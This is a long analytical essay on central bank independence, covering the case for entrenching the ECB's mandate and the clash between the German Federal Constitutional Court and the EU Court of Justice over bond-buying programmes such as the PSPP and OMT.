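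Legal protection does not guarantee independence, because a government can respect the central bank's statute and still appoint a friend to run it. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, using news reports to identify those with political motives. After a politically motivated change was announced, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and growth increased temporarily, much as the commitment model would predict. In economies where most changes were political, long-term inflation expectations exceeded the official target by about one percentage point, and where nearly all were, by more than two. Legal indices of independence showed no such relationship. The three economists had to use their judgement in doubtful cases and could have known how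 inflation had turned out, which may have influenced their classifications, but the contrast between law and practice is hard to explain by such bias alone.

The ECB's treaty mandate did not make it quicker than other independent central banks to respond to the inflation of 2021 to 2023. Högenauer and Mendes note that it was slower than its counterparts to raise interest rates and long played the problem down. Annual inflation peaked at 10.6% in the euro area, 11.1% in Britain and 9.1% in the United States, but these peaks are a poor measure of the mandates, because the war in Ukraine raised energy prices far more in Europe than in America.

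Inflation expectations are more informative. *Monetary policy and (dis)inflation*, an analysis by the Dutch central bank, reports that professional forecasters continued to expect inflation of around 2% in the longer term, while households expected higher inflation and disagreed widely. This fits the view that people who follow the ECB closely believed it would do its job. But long-term expectations also stayed fairly steady in the United States, where an ordinary law sets the central bank's mandate.

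### What an ordinary statute can do

If the model is right, a country needs a central bank with a firm goal and control of its own tools. A statute can provide both. In Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to reach it. Australia, Canada and New Zealand have similar arrangements, in which politicians set the goal or negotiate it with the bank. Högenauer and Mendes contrast them with the ECB, which in practice has gained some freedom over its goal as well as its tools. Peychev (2023) makes the same criticism of the ECB in *The primacy of the European Central Bank*.

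Mersch's own speech contains a point in favour of the statute. He cites research in which the link between independence and low inflation holds across periods and countries only for a narrow measure of independence, the bank's freedom to choose and use its instruments. The Bundesbank, the central bank that the euro's designers most admired, also owed its independence to an ordinary law of 1957 rather than the constitution. The German parliament could have amended that law at any time during the four decades in which the bank built its reputation.

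Defenders of entrenchment reply that an amendable law only moves the problem, since the next parliament can still break the promise. Under the model's assumptions, this seems only partly true. A government gains from inflation only if it surprises people, and repealing a central bank law takes months of public argument. By the time the repeal passes, unions and lenders will expect inflation of 2, and the government will face a loss of 12 instead of the 5.33 it hoped for. Even where some surprise remains, the obstacles to repeal only have to outweigh the gain from breaking the promise, which is 2.67 in the example, and making the law almost impossible to amend adds nothing once they do.

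This argument is weakest for long contracts. Wage bargainers can adjust to a slow repeal, but a pension fund that has bought a thirty-year bond cannot renegotiate when parliament changes the mandate. Barro and Gordon estimated in 1983 that, with US public debt at around $1 trillion, each extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. People who lend for thirty years may reasonably want a mandate that will outlast half a dozen parliaments, and they may accept a lower interest rate in return. This is probably the best economic argument for entrenchment, although entrenchment would also preserve any mistake in the mandate for thirty years.

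Parliaments have increased central bank independence more often than they have reduced it, according to a count by the economist Davide Romelli cited by IMFS (2026), a monetary research institute in Frankfurt. Legal reforms after 2016 increased independence in 35 cases and reduced it in 7. Independence that rests on an ordinary statute is still at risk. *Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, associates populism with the erosion of legal independence, even where governors keep their jobs.

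### Who authorised the choices

The question of what a democracy may hand over at all is separate from the economics. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed conditions for delegating to an independent agency. Legislators should do so only if they can state the agency's goal clearly enough to monitor, if society's preferences about that goal are settled, and if elected governments would have trouble sticking to it. Experts should expect the agency's tools to work. The agency should not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values, and the legislature must be able to supervise the arrangement.

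Ordinary interest rate policy largely meets this test, since it has a measurable goal and a known commitment problem. But it affects savers and borrowers differently, so Tucker's condition about distribution has to be a matter of degree. Large bond purchases meet the test less well. Çınar describes how commercial banks borrowed from the ECB at almost no interest and used much of the money to buy government bonds that paid more. The ECB's purchases of company bonds followed objective criteria, but they encouraged firms to buy back their own shares, which enriched shareholders. Parliamentary oversight is the other difficulty, since the European Parliament cannot rewrite the bank's objective. Högenauer and Mendes report that Tucker warns central banks against becoming too powerful, because people will then question their independence.

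Nik de Boer and Jens van 't Klooster took the argument further in *The ECB, the Courts and the Issue of Democratic Legitimacy after Weiss* (2020). In 1992 the member states authorised a central bank they expected to do a fairly narrow job. They did not decide whether it should buy government bonds on the scale of the PSPP, or which side effects it should accept, so the ECB had to settle such questions itself. Its choices can be sensible, and even lawful, without any elected body having authorised them. Closer review by judges would not provide that authorisation, since nobody elected them to make monetary policy either. Högenauer and Mendes report that de Boer and van 't Klooster want the ECB to coordinate with the EU's political institutions even when pursuing price stability.

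Çınar, writing in August 2026, adds a historical explanation. Supporters of independence used to argue that monetary policy has no lasting effect on output or jobs and was therefore a technical matter for experts. The crisis measures made that hard to believe, yet the legal framework built on it remains in force. Çınar calls this an interregnum, in which the old order has lost its justification and nothing has replaced it. That goes too far if it means that no justification is left, because one can accept that bond purchases make some people richer and still think that ministers would cause inflation before elections if they controlled monetary policy. But the distributive effects do undermine the claim that expertise can settle everything the treaties left open.

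Van der Sluis replies to these critics that national parliaments approved the ECB's design and deliberately chose its weak accountability. He calls it paternalistic to insist now that the bank needs more accountability to be legitimate, because this overrides what those parliaments decided. In his view, anyone who objects should challenge the democratic legitimacy of the treaties. Mersch also bases the ECB's legitimacy on ratification by the national parliaments and, in some countries, by referendum. But like the German court, he regards independence as an exception in a democracy. He does not want it extended, and he thinks the ECB's newer work in supervising banks needs stricter accountability.

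The national parliaments' approval of the mandate answers the charge that the ECB has no democratic basis. That approval is more recent than critics sometimes imply, since every member state had ratified the Lisbon treaty by 2009, and the treaty left the mandate as it was. The approval is a weaker answer to de Boer and van 't Klooster, who object to decisions that nobody had put to those parliaments. Defenders could add that the EU's legislators have never used their power to restrict the bond purchases, though this doesn't necessarily mean that they approve.

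Högenauer and Mendes propose amending the treaties so that the Council or the European Council could revise the ECB's mandate at regular intervals. This could again tempt politicians to seek a boom before an election, but a delay would reduce the temptation. If a new mandate took effect only three years after its adoption, most wage agreements and many loans would have expired by then, and few of the politicians who voted for it could count on a boom before their next election. Holders of long-term bonds would still bear some risk.

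### The US Federal Reserve

Congress can amend the Federal Reserve's mandate. In 1977 it gave the Fed the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Members have introduced bills to drop or reorder these goals, but the goals have remained in place for almost half a century. The Fed chose its own inflation target of 2% in 2012. Congress, unlike legislatures in the euro area, could overrule that choice.

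In the speech *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI*, Schnabel (2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, argues that a mandate giving employment equal rank with prices usually calls for the same policy as one that puts prices first. When demand is too strong, inflation rises and unemployment falls, so both mandates call for higher interest rates. They conflict only when lowering inflation means accepting fewer jobs. Even then, she argues, they often lead to similar decisions, and she gives the pandemic inflation as an example. If she is right, Europe would lose little by making the ECB's mandate easier to amend, but it would also gain little from an amendment that copied the American mandate.

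The recent dispute over the US Federal Reserve did not involve its mandate. President Trump has pressed the Fed to lower interest rates since he returned to office in 2025. Schnabel (2026) recalls in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* that Jerome Powell used his last press conference as chair to warn of "legal attacks" on the institution. The Edge Singapore reported that Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, then succeeded Powell.

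Two Bundesbank economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, measured how markets reacted to the president's posts and remarks about the Fed. In Nagel's account of their study, yields on US government bonds fell when the pressure rose, as expected if investors foresaw lower interest rates. But share prices and the dollar also fell, while gold rose. Expected inflation did not rise and may have slipped a little. This fits poorly with the simple commitment model, in which a less independent central bank leads to higher expected inflation. Nagel attributes the market reaction to investors' fears for American institutions in general.

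Fixing the Fed's goals in the constitution would not have prevented any of this, because the pressure came through appointments and threats. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, found in data from 155 countries that reforms improve monetary discipline, but they also discuss a "seesaw effect", in which governments that have granted independence by law try to regain control by choosing the governor. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, see substantial evidence that legal independence does not shield central banks from political pressure, and find that the pressure often works. They also want legislatures to be able to penalise a central bank that misses its objectives, which is hard to combine with a mandate like the ECB's.

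The EU treaties protect central bankers as well as the ECB's objective, as the Latvian governor's successful challenge to his suspension showed. Protecting the officials probably does more for the ECB's independence than making the objective in Article 127 hard to change. The EU could move the objective into ordinary law and keep the officials' protection in the treaties.

### How to tell the two apart

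Almost all of the research measures how independent central banks are, rather than how hard their laws are to change. The usual indices record who appoints the governor, who sets the goal and whether the bank may lend to the government. A researcher could add the majority needed to amend each rule, then compare equally independent banks whose rules differ in how hard they are to change. Mexico and Poland protect their central banks in their constitutions, while Britain and New Zealand rely on ordinary acts of parliament. If the banks with harder-to-change rules had no better record, the case for making the ECB's mandate so hard to amend would have to rest on the bargain between the euro countries.

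New Zealand provides something close to an experiment, because its parliament added employment to the central bank's objective in 2018 and removed it in 2023 while leaving the bank free to set interest rates. If an amendable mandate damages credibility, long-term inflation expectations should have moved when each change became likely. Germany's experience is less useful because the country changed its currency in 1999 at the same time as it replaced a central bank protected by statute with one protected by treaty.

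Long-term bond yields are the best place to look for evidence that entrenching a central bank's mandate is worthwhile. Changing the law takes a parliament time, so the risk of repeal should hardly affect the inflation investors expect over the next two years, but it should matter a good deal for inflation in twenty or thirty years. If entrenchment is worth having, investors should demand more compensation for the risk of distant inflation from countries whose parliaments can rewrite the mandate than from countries whose parliaments cannot, even where the central banks are equally independent today.

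## The case for the German court's ruling

Defenders of the German court's 2020 ruling argue that making a central bank's mandate hard to change achieves little if the bank can widen it by calling a new activity monetary policy, and the only court that reviews this claim accepts it. The Court of Justice is itself an EU institution. If it alone decides where the EU's powers end, the EU can acquire new powers without the consent of any national parliament, and the rule that every member state must approve a treaty change no longer offers any protection.

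German lawyers call the power to decide on one's own powers *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. In its May 2020 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court repeated that the Basic Law forbids Germany to give this power to the EU, and that the member states remain the "Masters of the Treaties". Even if judges at the EU's Court of Justice sincerely think that each generous reading of the treaties is the best one, each reading becomes a precedent for the next. Because reversing any of them takes unanimity among the member states, the EU's powers mostly grow. The German court warned of a continual erosion of the states' powers, gradual enough for outsiders to miss.

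The argument is stronger for a central bank than for most EU bodies. Under the Basic Law, all public authority exercised in Germany must be traceable to its citizens. German voters elected the parliament that approved the treaties, but nobody they have elected since can instruct the ECB. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 21 June 2016* (2016), on an earlier ECB programme, accepts this as an exception for monetary policy under Article 88 of the Basic Law. In return, it requires judges to read the ECB's mandate narrowly and review it strictly, so that democratic control is reduced no more than necessary. It cites the EU lawyer Alicia Hinarejos on this point. In the German court's view, the ECB is independent in how it uses its powers but not in deciding their extent. The Court of Justice held something similar in 2003, when the ECB tried to exclude the EU's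 fraud investigators.

A narrow mandate may also protect the ECB. If it can help indebted governments or weak banks whenever it cites price stability, they have a reason to press it for help. In its 2020 judgment, the German court argued that the Court of Justice's broad reading of the mandate exposes the ECB to this pressure.

Dieter Grimm, a former justice of the German court, described the clash of 2020 as "a long time coming". He argues more broadly that the EU treaties contain many detailed provisions that a country would leave to ordinary legislation. When judges interpret these provisions, they settle questions of policy, and no parliament can correct the result.

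Nobody can appeal against the German court's rulings either, so it too judges the limits of its own powers. Its defenders can answer that it claims only a power to refuse, since it can declare an EU act inapplicable in Germany but cannot set interest rates. This answer is incomplete for a shared currency, because the Bundesbank makes about a quarter of the national central banks' purchases under the PSPP, and if it stopped, the policy would change for every euro country.

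### How the right to vote leads to court

To bring a case to the constitutional court, Germans have to show that public authority has violated their own rights, not merely that a public body has broken the law. It is hard to see whose rights the ECB violates when it buys a bond.

The court found the missing right in Article 38 of the Basic Law, which guarantees the vote in Bundestag elections. A vote is meaningful only if the elected parliament decides things that matter. If the Bundestag gives away its powers, or if EU bodies take powers that nobody gave them, citizens can still vote but have less influence. The court therefore reads Article 38 as a right to be subject only to public authority that citizens can legitimate and influence. It derives the core of this right from human dignity. In its 2016 judgment, the court said that it is not enough for rulers to look after their subjects,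 however well they do it.

Every voter has this right, so any voter can sue. One of the complaints behind the 2016 judgment had 11,693 complainants. The right's core is also permanent, because Article 79(3) of the Basic Law protects the principle of democracy from constitutional amendment. Even a two-thirds majority in both chambers could not authorise the EU to define its own powers.

The court has kept the right narrow in other respects. Voters cannot use it to have judges review whatever the Bundestag decides. Nor can they challenge an ECB decision directly, because the ECB is not a German public authority. They have to accuse the German government and the Bundestag of failing to react to the decision, which the judges then examine as a preliminary question. Several complainants in the PSPP case had challenged the ECB's decisions directly and rewrote their applications after the court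 clarified this in 2016. The court dismissed the complaints of one group of nine entirely. It also refused to hear complaints about the Bundesbank's inaction, because the duty to guard the limits of EU power falls on constitutional organs such as the government and parliament, not on an administrative body like the Bundesbank.

The government and the Bundestag must monitor EU bodies and act if one of them clearly exceeds its powers. The court calls this duty the responsibility for integration. According to the 2016 judgment, the government can sue in Luxembourg, change how it votes in EU institutions or tell German authorities not to apply the act. The Bundestag has to debate the matter in a full public sitting so that voters can follow the arguments.

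The two can also work to legalise the act afterwards, by starting a treaty amendment that gives the EU the missing power. This option matters to the defence of the ruling because it means that, outside the core that Article 79(3) protects, the court insists only that elected legislators decide what the ECB should be allowed to do. In practice 27 states would have to agree, so the option is less useful than it sounds.

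### Maastricht, Lisbon and Honeywell

The doctrine began with challenges to the Maastricht Treaty, which created the euro. Opponents, among them the former European Commission official Manfred Brunner, argued that the treaty would strip the Bundestag of its powers. The Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) rejected their complaints on 12 October 1993. Its judgment, *BVerfGE 89, 155* (1993), allows Germany to belong to a supranational community as long as the people can still legitimate and influence what the community does. It also holds that Article 38 forbids transferring so many of the Bundestag's tasks that elections lose their meaning.

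The German government welcomed the court's 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty as a "pleasing confirmation and encouragement", according to *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993), a translated government paper from German History in Documents and Images. The treaty took effect on 1 November that year. But the judges had reserved the right to check whether EU acts stayed within the powers transferred to the EU, and German authorities would have to ignore acts that did not.

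The court also approved the Lisbon treaty, on 30 June 2009, but rejected part of the German law that accompanied it. That law gave the Bundestag and the Bundesrat too little say in EU decisions, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009). Parliament had to pass a stronger law before Germany could ratify the treaty. In the principles at the head of the judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) confirmed that it reviews whether the EU's legal acts stay within the powers conferred on the EU.

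The Lisbon judgment also set out a second kind of review, which protects Germany's constitutional identity. In an identity review, the judges ask whether Germany could have given the EU a certain power at all, while an ultra vires review concerns whether the member states did give it. The protected core of Germany's constitutional identity includes the Bundestag's control over the federal budget.

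Möllers, in *Constitutional Ultra Vires Review of European Acts Only Under Exceptional Circumstances*, recalls that many observers then wondered whether the German court would seek an open conflict or again threaten one without acting. The court answered on 6 July 2010 in a case about employment contracts. A German law had let firms hire people aged 52 or over for a fixed term without giving a reason. In *Mangold* (2005), the Court of Justice held that this was age discrimination, relying on a general principle of EU law that critics thought it had invented. Honeywell, a maker of car parts, lost a case against an employee because of *Mangold* and complained to the German court that the Court of Justice had acted ultra vires.

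Honeywell lost again, and the German court used the case to set a demanding test, which the 2016 judgment restates:

- The Court of Justice must first have the chance to rule on the EU act, and the German court normally adopts its interpretation.
- The breach must be manifest. No accepted method of legal interpretation may be able to justify the act. The Court of Justice also has a right to some errors, so a weak argument is not enough.
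- The breach must be structurally significant. It must shift powers from the member states to the EU in a way that matters for democracy, for instance by doing something that would otherwise need a treaty amendment.

The second condition is less strict than it appears, because a breach can be manifest even if some scholars deny it, and even if the judges need a long and careful argument to establish it. *Mangold* did not meet the third condition in any case, because an EU directive already covered age discrimination at work.

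Pechstein wrote in *Zur Honeywell-Entscheidung des BVerfG vom 6.7.2010* that the decision clearly restricted the court's review and eased its relations with Luxembourg. It also raised the worry that the court had turned its claim to review into a rhetorical façade. Justice Herbert Landau dissented because he thought the majority had made the conditions for review too strict.

Other national courts also claim such a power. The 2016 judgment lists ten countries, including France, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, whose courts hold that national constitutional law limits the primacy of EU law.

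### Gauweiler and the plan of 2012

On 14 January 2014 the German court referred questions to the Court of Justice for the first time. They concerned Outright Monetary Transactions, the ECB's unused 2012 plan to buy the bonds of countries in a rescue programme. The ECB had published the plan only as a press release. Under the plan, the ECB would focus on bonds with one to three years left to run, with no limit on the amount it could buy.

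The complainants included Peter Gauweiler, a conservative Bavarian politician after whom the case is named in Luxembourg. The Left party's parliamentary group brought a separate action against the Bundestag. Justice Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff dissented from the decision to refer the questions because she thought the court should not have taken the case. Mayer (2020) cites her dissent in the first footnote of *The Ultra Vires Ruling*, which is critical of the later PSPP judgment.

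The majority suspected that the plan was economic policy. The ECB would buy only selected countries' bonds, tie its purchases to the conditions of those countries' rescue loans, and so do much the same job as the rescue fund. The judges also asked whether unlimited purchases would circumvent the ban on monetary financing.

In its *Gauweiler* judgment of 16 June 2015, the Court of Justice approved the plan as monetary policy, mainly because the ECB's stated aim was to make its interest rate decisions work in every euro country. Since such programmes require difficult forecasts, the court allowed the ECB broad discretion and asked only that it use its expertise with care and accuracy. But the court also held that a bond-buying programme is valid only if it is proportionate, and that the ECB must examine all the relevant facts impartially and give adequate reasons. The German court later based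 much of its reasoning on these two requirements.

The German court accepted the Court of Justice's answer on 21 June 2016, though it had "serious objections". It complained that the Court of Justice had taken the ECB's stated aim on trust. The ECB said some countries' interest rates were too high because investors wrongly feared a break-up of the euro, but the Bundesbank and others disputed that anybody could measure how much of a rate was due to that fear. The German court also objected that the Court of Justice had considered the signs of economic policy one at a time instead of together, and had not answered the argument that an independent bank needs stricter review.

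The judges in Karlsruhe nevertheless found the result "at least tenable", because the Court of Justice had read binding limits into a loosely worded announcement. They allowed the Bundesbank to take part in the plan only if the ECB respected those limits. The ECB could not announce purchases in advance, and it had to cap their volume and set a minimum period between a bond's issue and its purchase. It could buy only the bonds of countries that could still borrow in the market. It could hold bonds until they matured only in exceptional cases, and it had to stop buying and resell the bonds once the intervention was no longer necessary.

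The Court of Justice had ample warning before the PSPP case. The German court repeated its criticism when it referred the programme in July 2017, and it proposed a different test. Under this test, judges should not dismiss an economic effect as indirect if the central bank intends or knowingly accepts it and it weighs about as much as the monetary aim.

### Why the answer on the PSPP did not bind

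The Court of Justice rejected this test in its *Weiss* judgment of December 2018. Under the *Honeywell* rules, its interpretation still bound the German court unless it was "not comprehensible" and therefore objectively arbitrary. The German word for "comprehensible", *nachvollziehbar*, describes reasoning that a reader can retrace step by step, so the original phrase is slightly milder than the English translation.

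The German court's argument begins with the Court of Justice's test for separating monetary from economic policy, which is based on a programme's aim and its instrument. The ECB's Statute expressly permits buying bonds, so the instrument raises no difficulty, and the Court of Justice accepted the ECB's own statement of its aim. Almost any bond purchase could pass this test, even one that used price stability as a pretext. The Court of Justice agreed that the PSPP affected banks and government borrowing, and that a government might seek the same effects through economic policy, but it gave those effects no weight in classifying the programme.

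Proportionality was then the only remaining limit on the ECB, and the German court found that the Court of Justice had made that test meaningless. At each stage the Court of Justice looked only for "manifest" errors. When it weighed the programme's benefits against its harms, it discussed little beyond the risk that central banks would lose money on the bonds. In the earlier example of the town that closes a road outside a school, this is like asking whether the closure strains the town's budget without considering its effect on ambulances. Under such a review, the ECB could choose any suitable means, even one that achieved little and caused much damage.

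The German court also accused the Court of Justice of departing from its own practice. When Germany defended its fixed prices for prescription medicines in 2016, the Court of Justice demanded statistics or other evidence that they were an appropriate measure. When a German church body claimed in 2018 that a job had to go to a church member, the Court of Justice held that review would be pointless if the organisation under review could settle doubtful points itself. The German court saw no explanation for treating the ECB more leniently. This is one of its better arguments, although the two cases concern trade between countries and individual rights, where judges have more experience than with inflation forecasts.

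In their view, the breach was also structurally significant. If the ECB may pursue economic policy by buying bonds, the member states have lost a power they could properly give up only by amending the treaties, with the German parliament's consent. The relevant part of *Weiss* was therefore ultra vires and had no force in Germany.

### What the ECB had not weighed

Having set aside that part of *Weiss*, the German court examined the ECB's decisions itself. It accepted the aim of raising inflation to just under 2%. It had some doubts about whether the purchases would work, but it followed the Court of Justice on that point too. However, it could not find any comparison between the monetary gains and the economic side effects in the decisions, the ECB's press releases or its officials' public statements. In the decisions, the ECB stated that inflation was still too low and that no milder means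 was available, but it did not forecast the side effects.

| Affected | What the judgment expected the ECB to consider |
|---|---|
| Governments | They borrow more cheaply, so they may postpone reforms and efforts to reduce their deficits |
| Banks | They pass risky government bonds to the Eurosystem, which improves their credit ratings, and have a reason to lend more |
| Savers | They risk losses, and private pensions earn lower returns |
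| Tenants and home owners | House prices rise, especially in large cities, perhaps almost to the point of a bubble |
| Shareholders | Share prices may also form a bubble |
| Unviable firms | Cheap credit keeps them in business |
| The Eurosystem | It may come to depend on governments, because it can no longer end the programme without endangering the currency union |

The last effect concerns the ECB's own freedom. If several governments can afford their debts only while the purchases continue, the ECB may have to keep buying even when it should stop to control inflation. The court adds that the side effects increase with a programme's size and length, so the ECB has to justify a long programme more thoroughly than a short one.

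Some of these effects help the same people that others harm. A saver may also own a house, and a tenant may keep a job because the economy grows faster. The judges wrote little about such gains. They did write, however, that it was not for them to decide how much weight each concern should get, but that the ECB must not ignore such effects completely.

### Monetary financing and constitutional identity

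The complainants lost on the two most serious charges. The German court followed *Weiss* on monetary financing, though it criticised much of the reasoning.

The German court said the Court of Justice had contradicted itself on advance announcements. In *Gauweiler*, the Court of Justice treated them as a danger, because a bank that knows the Eurosystem will buy a bond can safely buy it from the government first. In *Weiss*, it approved the ECB's announcements of its monthly purchases, reasoning that they made the programme more effective.

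The German court also objected to the secret waiting period between a bond's issue and the Eurosystem's first purchase. The Court of Justice knew only that the ECB counted the period in days rather than weeks, and had not asked for the further information the ECB had offered. At the 2019 hearing in Karlsruhe, which the ECB chose not to attend, the German judges learned that traders assumed a wait of five to fourteen days and had adjusted to it. They saw no good reason to keep the length secret afterwards, since no court could check whether the ECB had observed the waiting period without knowing how long it was.

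Still, the judges could not call the breach manifest once they had considered all the safeguards together. The most important were the 33% limit and the capital key, which kept the Eurosystem from favouring a particular country or becoming its majority creditor.

The German court's views of the two halves of *Weiss* differed less than the outcome suggests. It wrote that the Court of Justice had made some safeguards against monetary financing "largely ineffective" and proportionality "meaningless", but only the second criticism led it to refuse to follow the judgment. The best defence of treating the two differently is that several of the safeguards survived, while no weighing of side effects remained.

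The charge about constitutional identity concerned the Bundestag's control of the budget. If all the central banks shared the losses on each country's bonds, a large default could force Germany to put new capital into the Bundesbank to pay for decisions the Bundestag had not made. The risk was plausible, since the Bundesbank had raised its provisions for losses from €7.7 billion to €14.4 billion during 2012 under the Securities Markets Programme, an ECB scheme of 2010 with different rules on sharing losses.

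The German court found no breach of constitutional identity because the PSPP did not share losses on national government bonds. The Court of Justice had declined to answer only one question, whether the ECB could introduce such sharing, calling it hypothetical. The German court inventively reasoned that the question could be hypothetical only if EU law ruled out such sharing altogether, and concluded that the ECB could not introduce it later without a treaty amendment.

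### Missing reasons and unlawful purchases

The Federal Constitutional Court declared the ECB's decisions ultra vires, but it did not find that the purchases did more harm than good. According to its press release, the judges could not decide whether the programme was compatible with the treaties in substance without a proper assessment by the ECB. They found a violation in the failure of the government and the Bundestag to challenge the missing assessment, but left open whether the two should have pressed for an end to the purchases.

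In the road example, the judge requires the town to consider the ambulances and explain its decision, after which it may keep the road closed. The judgment is unclear about whether the ECB had failed to weigh the side effects or had only failed to show that it did. The formal ruling covers both with the phrase "neither assessed nor substantiated". The press release suggests that existing documents might have helped, but in the judgment the court asks for a new decision by the Governing Council.

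The German court's defenders need to explain why missing reasons show that the ECB lacked the power to act, since lawyers would often treat them as a flaw in how a body used its power. They can rely on *Gauweiler*, where the Court of Justice made proportionality a condition for a valid bond-buying programme. Monetary and economic policy overlap, and the treaties define neither. If proportionality marks the boundary between them, a central bank that has not weighed the economic effects of its programme has not shown that it stayed within monetary policy. Using proportionality to mark that boundary is the most disputed step in the ruling. Without it, the judges would have found only a poorly explained decision, which would hardly have met the *Honeywell* test.

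The court's orders are more consistent with a finding that the ECB had failed to give reasons than with a finding that its purchases were unlawful. The court required the government and the Bundestag to work towards a proportionality assessment by the ECB, for instance by making clear to the bank what they thought the law required. It saw no conflict with the ECB's independence, since the two bodies would be asking for an explanation, not a particular interest rate. They also had to keep monitoring the programme, including the purchases that had restarted in November 2019.

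The court gave its stricter order to the Bundesbank. Unless the Governing Council justified the programme in a new decision within three months, the Bundesbank had to stop buying bonds and arrange to sell those it already held, under a strategy agreed with the rest of the Eurosystem that could take many years. The court ruled by seven votes to one, and the dissenting justice published no opinion.

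Bündnis Bürgerwille, a campaign group that welcomed the ruling, predicted in *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)* that the ECB would struggle to give a convincing justification. The group argued that the ECB could no longer judge its own reasons, because the government and the Bundestag would need to be sure of avoiding another reprimand from the court. This probably overstates what the judgment demands. The judgment lists the effects that the ECB should consider but does not say how much weight each should carry, so a decision that discussed each one and found the monetary benefits greater would be hard to fault on the judgment's own terms.

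## The case for the Court of Justice and the ECB

If each country's highest court could decide for itself which EU acts were valid, the same act might bind a firm in Lisbon but not its competitor in Berlin. Supporters of the Court of Justice argue that each of the 27 member states accepts common rules because the others must follow them too. If a country's judges could exempt it from an inconvenient rule, it would still benefit from the others' compliance, and they would soon want the same exemption. Supporters conclude that EU law needs one court with final authority, and that an occasional mistake by that court does less harm than 27 rival interpretations.

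The argument is stronger still for a shared currency, because the ECB cannot run one monetary policy for Germany and another for Italy. Nineteen countries used the euro in 2020. If the highest court in each had an independent 5% chance of blocking a bond-buying programme, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one would block it. The courts' demands might also conflict. German judges could require the ECB to give more weight to savers, who want higher interest rates, while Portuguese judges required it to give more weight to the unemployed, who would gain from lower ones. Having to satisfy both would leave the ECB with little independence, even if finance ministers had no control over it.

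### Where the last word comes from

The treaties contain no article on the primacy of EU law. The Court of Justice established the rule in 1964, in *Costa v ENEL*. Italy had nationalised its electricity industry, and Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who owned shares in one of the companies, refused to pay a small bill from the new state supplier, ENEL. He argued that the nationalisation breached the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. Italy's constitutional court had just held that the nationalisation law prevailed over the treaty because parliament had passed it later.

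The Court of Justice disagreed. It reasoned that the member states had limited their own sovereign rights, and that common rules would lose their purpose if any parliament could override them with a later law. No domestic provision, "however framed", could prevail over law that came from the treaty. In 1970 the court applied this to national constitutions as well. It then set out what primacy required of ordinary judges in *Amministrazione delle Finanze dello Stato v Simmenthal S.p.A.* (1978). The Advocate General in that case argued that all Italian courts had to apply directly applicable Community law, even though Italy's constitutional court could strike down conflicting national law.

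When the member states signed the Lisbon treaty in 2007, they attached a declaration recalling this case law, which supporters of the Court of Justice can cite as consent. But the declaration covers law that the EU has adopted "on the basis of the Treaties", and the German court holds that an ultra vires act has no such basis. Primacy determines which of two valid rules prevails, not whether a rule is valid. The Court of Justice bases its claim to the sole power to decide whether an EU act is valid on a separate case, Foto-Frost (1987), which concerned duties on imported binoculars.

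In 1980 and 1981 Foto-Frost, a West German dealer in photographic goods, bought East German binoculars from traders in Denmark and Britain. Trade between the two Germanys was free of customs duty, so the customs office charged nothing. It later decided that the exemption covered only direct trade, but thought it wrong to bill Foto-Frost, which had completed its declarations correctly and had no reason to suspect a mistake. The European Commission insisted that the office bill the dealer for DM 64,346.53. A finance court in Hamburg doubted that the Commission's decision was valid and asked the Court of Justice whether it could itself declare the decision invalid.

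*Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987) held that a national court may find a Community act valid but may not declare it invalid. The Court of Justice reasoned that disagreement among national courts about validity would endanger the unity of the common legal order and leave people uncertain which rules applied. The treaty already gave the Court sole power to annul acts challenged directly, and it would be incoherent to let national judges do the same by another route. The Court was also better placed to decide, because the institution responsible for the act could defend it there. The judges left room for an exception in urgent interim proceedings. They then declared the Commission's decision in the case invalid themselves, so the dealer, Foto-Frost, won.

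The treaty's wording gave this monopoly little support. It said that lower courts "may" refer questions of validity and that courts of last instance must, which suggests that a lower court could also decide alone. The earlier coal and steel treaty had expressly made the Court's power exclusive, but the drafters of the later treaty did not copy that clause. Advocate General Mancini called the question one of the thorniest the Court had ever faced and listed seven German judgments that had claimed the power without restriction. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer* (2005) described the duty to refer before declaring an act invalid as purely a product of case law.

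This gap helps the Hamburg court more than the German constitutional court, which the treaty requires, as a court of last instance, to refer questions to the Court of Justice. The constitutional court did so in 2017. But the treaty does not state whether such a court may reject the answer. Here too, the Court of Justice itself created the rule that it may not.

### The *Weiss* judgment

Fifteen judges heard *Weiss* in July 2018, with written views from six governments, the Commission, the ECB and the Bundesbank. In their judgment of 11 December, they first asked whether the PSPP was monetary policy. They looked at its aim and its instruments, as the Court had done in *Pringle* and *Gauweiler*. The aim was to return inflation to just under 2%, and they saw no manifest error in the ECB's choice of that figure. The instrument was buying bonds in the market, which the Statute allows.

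The German court wanted economic effects to count against a programme if the ECB knowingly accepted them and they weighed about as much as the monetary aim. *The ECB’s PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises why its judges rejected this test. A central bank can influence inflation only through the real economy. It raises prices by encouraging people to borrow, spend and hire, and it foresees these effects. If it could not use measures with foreseeable economic effects, it might be unable to do its job, especially when there was a risk of falling prices. This is a good argument against banning all foreseeable effects, but it does not fully answer the German proposal, which covered only large ones.

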